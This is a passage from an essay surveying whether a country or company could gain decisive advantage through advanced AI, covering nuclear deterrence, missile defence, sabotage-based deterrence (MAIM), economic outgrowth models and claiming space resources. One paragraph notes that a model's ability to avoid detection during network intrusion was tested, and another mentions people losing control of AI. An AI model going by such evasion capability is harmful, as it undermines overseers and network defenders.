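A country doesn't need advanced AI to make trucks drive faster, cover roads with nets or build decoy launchers. In a crisis it could also shoot down the satellites that watch for its launchers. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thinks AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his argument that AI could become a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective.

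### Missile defence and command systems

A defence against long-range missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect them, predict their paths and hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Attacking missiles can release decoys that cost much less than interceptors. AI could help distinguish decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data about them, and rivals can stage misleading missile tests.

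If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing investment. Pimpale argues that AI could cut the leader's costs of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, while a rival without such AI would pay as much as before. In his example, the interceptor then costs the leader $100,000, and the leader can easily afford enough of them.

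But a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. Even that would be difficult. At the two American rocket companies that Pimpale examines, research accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all this work for free, costs would still be between a third and a half of their current level. For a tenfold reduction, manufacturing and launch costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

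Some of the costs of missile defence might fall. Pimpale notes that the instrument a satellite uses to measure its orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. A leader with a much larger economy could also afford to spend more on defence than its rival spends on missiles. So superintelligence might eventually make missile defence affordable, but Pimpale's evidence doesn't show that it would within ten years.

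A perfect shield against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a country could smuggle weapons into its rival's territory beforehand. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) recommends that the United States prepare many ways to deliver its weapons, including some it has developed but chosen not to deploy, so that no single breakthrough can defeat them all.

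An attacker might instead stop the order to retaliate. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and communications centres. AI could help find mobile command posts, but it can do little against a bunker 700 metres underground that can survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible danger. Even a short disruption might give the attacker time to destroy more submarines and trucks.

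To prepare such an attack, the attacker would probably have to stay hidden in the enemy's network for a long time, and an enemy that discovered the intrusion might interpret it as the start of a nuclear war. GPT-6 Astra had mediocre results at avoiding detection, though later models may do better. Some countries have also arranged to retaliate without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

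### Can rivals adapt in time?

All of these countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives the leader new military capabilities faster than its rivals can adapt. Large deterrent forces change slowly. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to US warheads usually take about ten years. Nets and decoys are much quicker to produce.

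Rivals would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors long before the leader had finished deploying them. But they might not notice if an AI system suddenly became much better at analysing data the leader already collected, and so could become vulnerable without knowing it.

James Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier, contributed to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues report that he thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. Geist goes further, suggesting that some of the problems may be too complex for any computer. These are reasonable arguments against assuming that intelligence can solve everything, but they are less convincing as predictions about weapons and sensors that nobody has invented yet.

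The leading country's government would also have to learn to use the new capabilities, trust them and decide to attack. Fear of killing millions of people has been one restraint on nuclear attack, but that restraint may weaken. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing the deaths from a disarming strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands.

Adapting can also be dangerous. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may allow lower-ranking officers to launch nuclear weapons. A country could therefore keep its second-strike capability while the risk of accidental nuclear war rises.

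### Why expecting one winner invites attack

Rivals may act before anyone knows whether a lead would be decisive. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) predicts that if AI automates AI research and no international agreement stops dangerous development, one superpower will gain permanent dominance, people will lose control of AI, or a trailing superpower will attack the leader's AI programme and start a major war. The trailing country attacks if it can see that it will otherwise lose everything, and it is more likely to see this when progress is predictable or the leader fails to hide its programme.

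The model assumes that all of a country's important capabilities depend on how good its best AI is at AI research. If factories, stolen technology or nuclear weapons also matter a great deal, the trailing country has less reason to despair. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney estimates that a country with sole possession of superintelligence would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. This figure is his judgement, but a government might attack on a much lower estimate if it thought its survival was at stake.

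Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and d is the share of what is at stake that war would destroy. Because Δ cannot be greater than 1, the condition can never hold if war would destroy half or more of what is at stake. In this model, the leader's own nuclear weapons should therefore protect it from open attack, even by a rival that expects to lose everything later. Sabotage does much less damage. If a cyberattack could stop the leader's project for good, with losses of only 2 per cent of what is at stake, an expected shift of just over two percentage points would justify it. But the leader might retaliate, which could lead to a far more destructive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also warns that some governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to preserve their sovereignty.

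Defensive projects can create the same pressure, as in the earlier example of a shield over a country's cities. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a leading military power might strike first if it expected its rivals to develop truly effective missile defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that countries that fear losing their nuclear weapons would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. They might then launch their weapons in response to a false alarm, even if a disarming strike was impossible.

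Expecting one winner also encourages countries to try to finish first, even with AI they know to be unsafe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which a country that waits is dominated by its rival and faces the same risk of catastrophe from unsafe AI, whereas a country that waits in a nuclear standoff usually survives. A worse catastrophe therefore gives a country in the AI race no more reason to wait. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this situation a "suicide region". The conclusion assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the danger. In practice, a country that slowed down might give its rival time to be more careful, or persuade it to slow down too.

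Governments don't yet seem to be acting on such fears. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence, although in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. That could change quickly if one country made an obvious breakthrough.

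A leader that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to limit what it could do to them. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses adding a requirement to respect other countries' sovereignty to the rules for an AI system's behaviour, using hardware to keep AI from acquiring certain capabilities, and changing who can authorise its military use. Rivals would need to be able to check these limits and believe the leader could not remove them after it had won.

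### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. Every state would expect this, so none would try.

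Rivals could begin by spying and secretly interfering with an AI system's training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and bomb them only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance, so that a limited attack doesn't turn into a general war. They also recommend building data centres away from cities. They argue that AI projects are already so easy to sabotage that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) describes the current situation, whether or not governments adopt it as a policy.

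RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr disputed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr restated their objections in 2026. They think neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might also be able to block the attack.

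The objection about hundreds of sites is convincing if the aim is to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but delaying one project may require far less. But a cyberattack that delays the leader by three months does little for a rival that is two years behind, unless the rival can repeat it many times. The leader would probably repair the weakness after the first attack, and it might retaliate instead of giving up.

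States would also have to know when to attack. Mazarr and his colleagues see no obvious threshold and fear that each side would watch the other with growing paranoia. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that one side attacked because it wrongly believed the other was about to succeed, the chance of at least one mistaken attack over ten years would be about 40 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. That would be a clearer threshold than superintelligence, but outsiders might struggle to tell how much of the research people still did.

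Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing mainly that the alternatives are worse. Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued that superpowers would not accept a large disadvantage in AI, whatever their official policy. If they are right, rejecting MAIM would not remove the danger of sabotage, and governments would still need to agree on limits. But this argument doesn't address the objection that openly preparing for sabotage could make a mistaken attack more likely.

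MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence. Mazarr points out that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to disable the other's AI projects. He would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while both protect and disperse their computers and prepare their societies for AI-related disasters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

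Mazarr's approach works best if superintelligence arrives through many small and uneven improvements, as he expects. In that case, no single improvement gives a rival much reason to attack, and well-protected data centres make everyone safer. But if a lead could become decisive within months, protecting the leader's data centres would remove its rivals' last means of stopping it, giving them a reason to attack before the protection was ready.

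## Could one country or company outgrow all the others without fighting?

A country that could not safely attack its rivals might still outgrow them. The first section's example assumed that the larger economy grew faster. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson gives a reason why advanced AI might cause the larger economy to grow faster. He calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

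### Growth that keeps speeding up

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years whatever their size. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both keep growing at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson thinks this would change once AI and robots could do all the work that people do. A rich country today can build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. With advanced AI it could spend its output on more labour, use that labour to produce more output, and spend that on more labour again. The growth rate would then keep rising, which economists call superexponential growth. He models it as

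Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40 and do not trade or copy each other's technology. If k is 0.0005, the larger one grows at 3 per cent a year at first and the smaller one at 2 per cent:

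| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 (kt = 0.015) | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader's share changes little for twenty years and then rises sharply. Four months after the last row, the formula gives the leader infinite output. Growth would eventually run into some physical limit, so the formula can describe only part of any real path.

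The follower always reaches each level of output a fixed time after the leader, which in this example is 16 years and eight months. As with weapons, a lag matters more when progress is faster. Davidson gives the example of a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3 per cent. If both economies eventually double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large as its rival and has more than 99 per cent of their combined output. If they only ever double every ten years, the same lag leaves the leader with about 72 per cent. The argument depends on growth far faster than any large economy has achieved, though Davidson thinks that in the limit of technology both AI labour and factories could double in weeks.

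### Trade and the need for more than half

The equation treats each country as self-contained. Countries that trade share the benefits of each other's growth, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it stopped trading and the other 75 per cent traded freely among themselves, then under the same equation the American share would fall below 5 per cent by the time the rest of the world's economy had grown tenfold.

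Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. A country above that threshold could refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest. It could also threaten to stop trading unless others accepted terms that preserved its lead.

He thinks a country could reach the threshold through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would have about 70 per cent. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. Britain is a weak precedent because its rise took four centuries, ended far below half, and stopped as other countries industrialised. It also never had to overtake all other countries combined, as a country going from 25 to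 70 per cent would.

A bloc could start above the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output. But such a thin majority would widen slowly. In his equation, the bloc's share would be only 55 per cent after its output had grown tenfold, 75 per cent after hundredfold growth and 95 per cent after roughly thousandfold growth. If Canada left in the meantime, the bloc would lose its majority.

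No country or bloc is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in many countries, and one essential machine comes only from the Dutch company ASML. A country that suddenly cut itself off would have to rediscover what foreign suppliers already know. Davidson imagines that ending trade cuts every country's output to a third, so a country that had 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent. It could also reduce the damage by separating gradually.

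He also thinks the loss might not last long. Recovering from a threefold fall in output takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 37 years at 3 per cent growth but 11 days if output doubles every week. This reply works only if growth is already extremely fast when trade ends. It also assumes that everyone's output falls by the same proportion. The leader would lose its majority if its output fell from 60 to 20 while that of the others, who could still trade with each other, fell from 40 to 20.

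### Technological diffusion

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventor to others by trade, copying, publication or theft. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover, which is why Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades.

AI has spread in the same way so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to reason, which made similar models much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its output. Chips and robots are no easier to protect, because a rival needs only a few to take apart and study.

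Davidson's equation leaves diffusion out, but it is easy to add. Suppose that in the 60:40 example the follower's growth rate makes up some fixed part of the difference between its own growth and the leader's. The leader's share then depends on how large that part is:

| Leader's output has grown | No diffusion | Half the difference made up | Nine-tenths made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 86% | 72% | 62% |
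| 100-fold | 98% | 86% | 64% |
| 1,000-fold | 99.8% | 94% | 67% |

If followers copy only some of the leader's advances, the leader's share still rises, but more slowly. If copying lets them grow as fast as the leader, the shares stay at 60 and 40, and if they grow faster, as Japan and China did, they catch up. The outcome therefore depends on whether copying can keep pace with invention once AI does both.

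Davidson expects a lot of diffusion unless somebody works hard to prevent it, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside whichever country leads. An American superintelligence would be worth most to its owners if they could combine it with those factories. For example, it might tell workers in Germany how to use their existing machines to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. If several American AI companies competed for the German business, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

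Every such sale makes the buyer and the seller richer, but the rest of the world also learns something about the technology from it. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the world would therefore have to ban many profitable deals, accepting a smaller economy now for a larger share later. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, or that China would lead a bloc of its own. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it, using obedient AI systems to control the economy.

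Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would be easier than this suggests. In his 2019 essay, he imagines several research projects that can publish their discoveries or keep them secret. Suppose the leading project makes 12 discoveries a month, four others make 10 each, and all five publish half. After a year, the leader can use 384 discoveries and each of the others can use 372. If only the leader stops publishing, it can still use 384, but each of the others can use only 300. The leader gains a large advantage even though the others together make more than three times as many discoveries.

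Kokotajlo also argues that leaks and spying would not speed up just because research did. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project would.

Replying to Davidson's essay, he added that secrecy should get easier once AI systems do the research. Few or no people would know the important secrets, and a human spy could not join a team of AI researchers in a data centre. Copying a finished product would not help much if human engineers needed months to understand it, because by then the leader's faster research would have made it obsolete.

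Davidson answered that if the followers have good AI too, copying should speed up as much as inventing, since someone with a robot to take apart starts with more clues than its inventor had. He and Kokotajlo mostly disagree about whether followers would have such AI in time. Kokotajlo is probably right about spies, but secrecy inside the laboratory doesn't stop technology from spreading through foreign factories, and a leader that kept its technology out of those factories would have to build its own. An AI research staff is also easier to steal than a human one, because a thief who copies the system's trained parameters gets all the researchers at once.

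### Would the winners stay together?

A bloc that outgrows the rest of the world also sets a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Twenty-six of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited to join the first bloc can see that the next one might exclude them, so they might prefer that no bloc formed at all.

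Davidson thinks this would not necessarily stop them. People join coups despite similar risks. Members of a bloc might use AI to help bind themselves to an agreement, or they might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group could use as a reason to exclude the others. If the winner is a single country, its government can prevent half the economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the arguments about ideology and government the most convincing. The government argument holds only as long as the government is stronger than whoever owns the AI.

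He concludes that a bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow everyone else if it accepted the short-term cost and made a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether diffusion would keep an American-led bloc below 90 per cent. He adds that even a temporary lead could become permanent if its holder used it to claim most of the resources of space.

Davidson deliberately leaves out war. Rivals who expected to be outgrown would have the same motive to attack as the declining state in Powell's model, which fights now because it expects worse terms later. Economic size also gives less control over a nuclear power than Bostrom's phrase "complete world domination" implies. Winter-Levy pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate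 to either. A much richer country might eventually find a way to disarm them, but it would need the military breakthroughs discussed in the previous section.

### Could a company do it?

A company would find it harder to get started than a country would, but it can coordinate its actions better. Its managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors catch up, so diffusion is less of a problem. Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world.

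A country or company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might automate AI research before its competitors, then use its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable laws, or sabotage other projects. The monopoly would give it nearly all of the world's high-quality mental labour. But it would still have very few factories, and would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before another company caught up.

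The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. A company trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to start with a small stock of capital that could reproduce itself, such as robots that build robot factories. Starting with $1 trillion, it would need nine doublings to exceed $400 trillion. If its monopoly lasted nine months after it acquired that first trillion, its capital would have to double every month.

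Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work, so he thought the company would probably not outgrow everyone else. He later revised this view because he decided that the relevant moment was the end of a rapid series of improvements in AI software, when the company's AI would be much more capable and might design faster-growing factories. That makes the outcome more plausible, but nobody has built a factory that copies itself in a year, let alone a month.

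The speed of doubling matters much more than the starting sum. A company that began with $250 billion instead of $1 trillion would need only two more doublings. But if each doubling took a year, even $1 trillion might not be enough after nine years. It would have grown to $512 trillion, while everyone else's capital, growing by 3 per cent a year, would have reached $522 trillion. Nine years is also a very long time for a company to keep a monopoly on AI and hold off a government that can see it gaining the industrial base to challenge the state.

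### Decisive economic advantage

Davidson's leader needs superexponential growth. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) asks whether a lead could also keep growing through ordinary business feedback, in which widespread use improves the AI and the profits pay for more computers. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that this feedback widens until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance.

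His model follows a leading and a trailing bloc through three gaps: x is the gap in the quality of their AI technology, z the gap in how widely they have put AI to work, and h the gap in the hardware available to run it. The gaps are logarithms of ratios. A gap of 0 means that the blocs are equal, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has a hundred times as much. Each year the gaps change as follows:

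change in x = φ − ax + β·min(z, h)

change in z = ξ − bz + ρx − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = ψ − ch + μy

The damping rates a, b and c measure how quickly each gap would close by itself. (Sytsma writes them as λ with the opposite sign.) Diffusion enters the model through a, the damping rate of the technology gap. If a is 0.14, followers close half the gap in about five years. If a is negative, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap widens by itself, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

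The other constants link the gaps. Using AI yields data and experience that improve the technology (β), and better technology is worth using more widely (ρ). A hardware shortage limits how much AI a bloc can deploy (τ). The income gap y lets the richer bloc buy more hardware (μ). The constants φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a head start that fades.

In the simplest case, the head start is over, hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts immediately, so only the technology and deployment gaps (x and z) matter. Suppose the damping rate is 0.2 for the technology gap and 0.3 for the deployment gap, and the effects of each gap on the other, β and ρ, are both 0.3. Each gap would close if the other were zero. But a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of 0.3/0.3 = 1, which can sustain a technology gap of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. This is larger than the initial technology gap, so both gaps grow.

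In general, the gaps diverge when βρ > ab, meaning that the product of the cross-effects exceeds the product of the damping rates. Here those products are 0.09 and 0.06, so the gaps diverge. If the cross-effects were 0.2 each, their product would be 0.04, and the gaps would close. Sytsma's result means that gaps can widen even when diffusion acts to narrow them in every part of the economy, if the feedback between the parts is strong enough.

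The follower may lose very slowly, though. If both gaps start at 0.1 in the diverging example, the leader's income is initially 22 per cent higher than the follower's. It is 80 per cent higher after 20 years and a hundred times as high after 58 years. A government would have decades to respond, and the constants are unlikely to stay fixed for that long.

A hardware shortage slows this loop but can create another one, in which the richer bloc buys more computers, learns more from running them and becomes richer still. When hardware is the constraint and investment adjusts quickly, the gaps grow if βμ > a(c − μ). For example, suppose the damping rate is 0.2 for technology (a) and 0.25 for hardware (c), and β is 0.5. If μ is 0.1, which Sytsma compares to a wartime mobilisation, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.03, so the gaps grow. If μ is 0.02, the left side is 0.01 and the right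 side is 0.046, so they close. Slow investment delays the widening of the income gap in his model, but when hardware is plentiful it cannot make a growing gap close.

### Four thousand simulations

Nobody knows the values of most of these constants, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He based some ranges on past technologies. For example, he based the range for the deployment gap's damping rate partly on the spread of smartphones, and the range for the hardware gap's on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. He found no evidence on the values of β and ρ, so he allowed anything from 0 to 1. The simulations covered fast and slow investment, and head starts of 3 to 24 months.

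In about 21 per cent of the runs, the model's conditions for convergence held. In 28 per cent the gaps diverged without reaching a hundredfold difference in income, and in 51 per cent they reached it. A longer head start and faster investment both made the extreme result more common:

| Length of head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
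|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for the technology gap's feedback, so they are not probabilities that one bloc will dominate. He treated every value from strong damping of 0.30 to self-reinforcement of 0.50 as equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is self-reinforcing, so roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs contained an intelligence explosion by assumption. He derived the upper limit by guessing that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives diffusion.

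Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. Nearly four in five runs with an intelligence explosion reached that gap, compared with about one in eighteen of the roughly 1,500 runs without one. Reinvestment in hardware was the main cause in 80 of the 82 runs that reached it without an explosion, and the loop between technology and deployment was in the other two. In Sytsma's simulations, an extreme lead seldom happened without an intelligence explosion, though he is right that a decisive lead doesn't require one.

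Many of the diverging runs also ended with only a small gap. In those that fell short of a hundredfold gap, the leader's income was only about 30 per cent higher on average. Few people would call that lead decisive after 20 years, but these runs count as decisive because the gap would keep growing under the model's equations.

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. A policy of "full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its expansion of hardware. "Ecosystem containment" instead keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules. The policies prevented the hundredfold gap in these shares of the runs that would otherwise have reached it:

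| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 67% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helps most when there is an intelligence explosion. In those runs, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower starts early, but the benefit shrinks quickly with a later start. Only about 80 runs have no explosion. In these, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, so Sytsma's conclusion that timing matters more than strength fits them less well.

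A trailing bloc could deny chips to the leader only if it had unusual leverage, such as control of something the leader could not replace, as the Netherlands has with ASML's machines. Today the leader is the one restricting chips, with the United States using export controls to hold back China.

The model leaves out most other ways the world might respond, including alliances, third countries and explicit trade. It also assumes that AI stays under its owners' control. Because its equations are linear, gaps can grow forever. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, because there was more to copy, some of the runaway gaps would level off at a large size.

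### Would people still be a bottleneck?

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much, even if it can do all work as well as people can. Past growth supports their view. American output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, and neither electricity nor computers changed that rate for long.

One good reason for doubt is that slow steps can hold back a whole economy, just as testing and production can hold back new weapons. Suppose AI eliminates the human effort in 90 per cent of an economy's work, but the remaining 10 per cent takes as much effort as before. Output can then rise at most tenfold. In the 60:40 example, the leader would stop at 86 per cent of world output, and a bloc that began with 50.5 per cent would stop at 55 per cent.

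Davidson avoids this limit by assuming that AI and robots can do everything people do. That removes human labour as a bottleneck, but experiments still take time, and mines and power stations still need land, materials and perhaps permission. A superintelligence could find ways around many of these limits, but the growth argument requires it to get around nearly all of them, in one country, before others copy what it has done.

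Sytsma similarly assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so adding more AI never brings diminishing returns. He says this is unusual in economics, where technology more often makes workers more productive rather than replacing them. In an appendix, he relaxes the assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, though its timing may change.

That finding depends on how easily AI can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for perfect substitutes and below 1 when each kind of labour depends heavily on the other. With an elasticity of 2, Sytsma's formula implies that 1 per cent more AI adds 0.5 per cent to effective labour when there is as much AI labour as human labour, and 0.9 per cent when there is a hundred times as much, so the diminishing returns fade as AI spreads. With an elasticity of 0.5, the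 gain instead falls from 0.5 per cent to 0.01 per cent. A leader could then keep doubling its AI workforce and gain almost nothing, while followers with much less AI caught up.

Before anyone has superintelligence, economists could start to tell these cases apart by tracking the share of income that goes to human workers. As AI becomes abundant, that share should fall if AI replaces people easily, but hold steady or rise if people remain a bottleneck, because whoever does the last essential tasks can charge more and more for them.

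## Would the first to reach the resources of space get most of them?

A country that cannot grow any faster on Earth could look for energy and materials in space. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and almost all the rest passes into empty space. A country that collected all of the Sun's light, and had enough raw materials to use it, would have about two billion times as much energy as a rival that captured all the sunlight reaching Earth.

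In his Forethought essay, Tom Davidson argues that a country could use the resources of space to make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gives the United States 90 per cent of world output. Its technology will eventually stop improving, and other countries will catch up. But if the United States claims 90 per cent of the solar system's energy while it is ahead, the others can copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy.

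Davidson is less sure that claiming resources would make a lead larger, and leaves the question open. A country's lead would grow only if its share of the resources exceeded its share of world output, for example if a country with 60 per cent of output took more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Rivals who expected the leader to dominate them afterwards would have good reason to resist, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty.

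### How much is a head start worth?

Suppose two countries put solar collectors in space and use the power to make more collectors. Each country's capacity doubles in a time T. They start with equal capacity, but one starts earlier by a time L. When there is no more sunlight to claim, the leader's share is

2^(L/T) / (1 + 2^(L/T))

| Head start, in doublings | Leader's capacity compared with follower's | Leader's share |
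|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% |
| 7 | 128 | 99.2% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 99.98% |

A one-year head start gives the leader only 52 per cent of the resources if capacity doubles every ten years, but nearly all of them if it doubles every month. Going from using the sunlight that reaches Earth to using the Sun's whole output takes about 31 doublings, or more than 700 years at today's growth rate of 3 per cent a year.

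If both countries start together and double at the same rate, their shares don't change, but a small difference in speed compounds over so many doublings. If the leader's doubling time is 10 per cent shorter, the follower completes about 28 doublings in the time the leader takes to complete 31, and the leader ends up with a share of about 90 per cent.

All this assumes exponential growth until all the sunlight is in use. If a scarce material instead limits each country to adding the same amount of capacity every year, a leader that starts one year early and finishes after 20 years gets only 51 per cent. The formula also leaves out fighting, which could help either side.

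### Taking Mercury apart

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with energy collectors. A solid shell would be unstable, so engineers who study the idea usually imagine a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors in orbit.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how automated machines could dismantle Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They use a tenth of the power to launch material into space, and the rest goes into processing the material or is lost. Five years later that material has become thin collectors in orbit, which beam power back to Mercury and speed up the mining. In the paper's calculation, Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed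 in the last four.

Growing from one square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings. These average eight months each, including five more years to place the last collectors. At that rate, a one-year head start would give the leader about 74 per cent of the Sun's output, and a five-year head start 99.5 per cent.

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show what physics allows, not to predict that anyone would build a swarm this way. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) says that a fully independent self-replicating factory is beyond current technology. Its plan relies on equipment from Earth at first and would probably cost $500 billion or more. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, the sometimes-cited fact that fruit flies can double their numbers in days is weak evidence about how fast AI-run industry could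 grow.

The Mercury plan also has critics, including thequantummilkman in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Heat is an obvious difficulty. Lifting all of Mercury's material against its gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If the machines did this in four years and produced as much waste heat as useful work, the surface would have to reach about 7,600 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to radiate the heat away. Keeping it below 1,000 kelvin would make the work take more than 13,000 years. Builders could add enormous radiators or mine asteroids, which have almost no gravity and far more surface area for their mass. But under the plan as written, the eight-month doubling time cannot last to the end.

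The share of its power that a country reinvests also matters a great deal. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) models a swarm that factories on Mars build and launch. If the builders reinvest 99 per cent of the power in construction, the swarm can supply 10 to 100 terawatts after about 45 years, compared with the roughly 20 that people use today. If they reinvest 30 per cent, exponential growth begins only after 115 years, and at 10 per cent it still hasn't begun after 125 years. A government or machine willing to wait could therefore beat a rival with the same technology whose citizens wanted the power now.

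### Could a weaker country start first?

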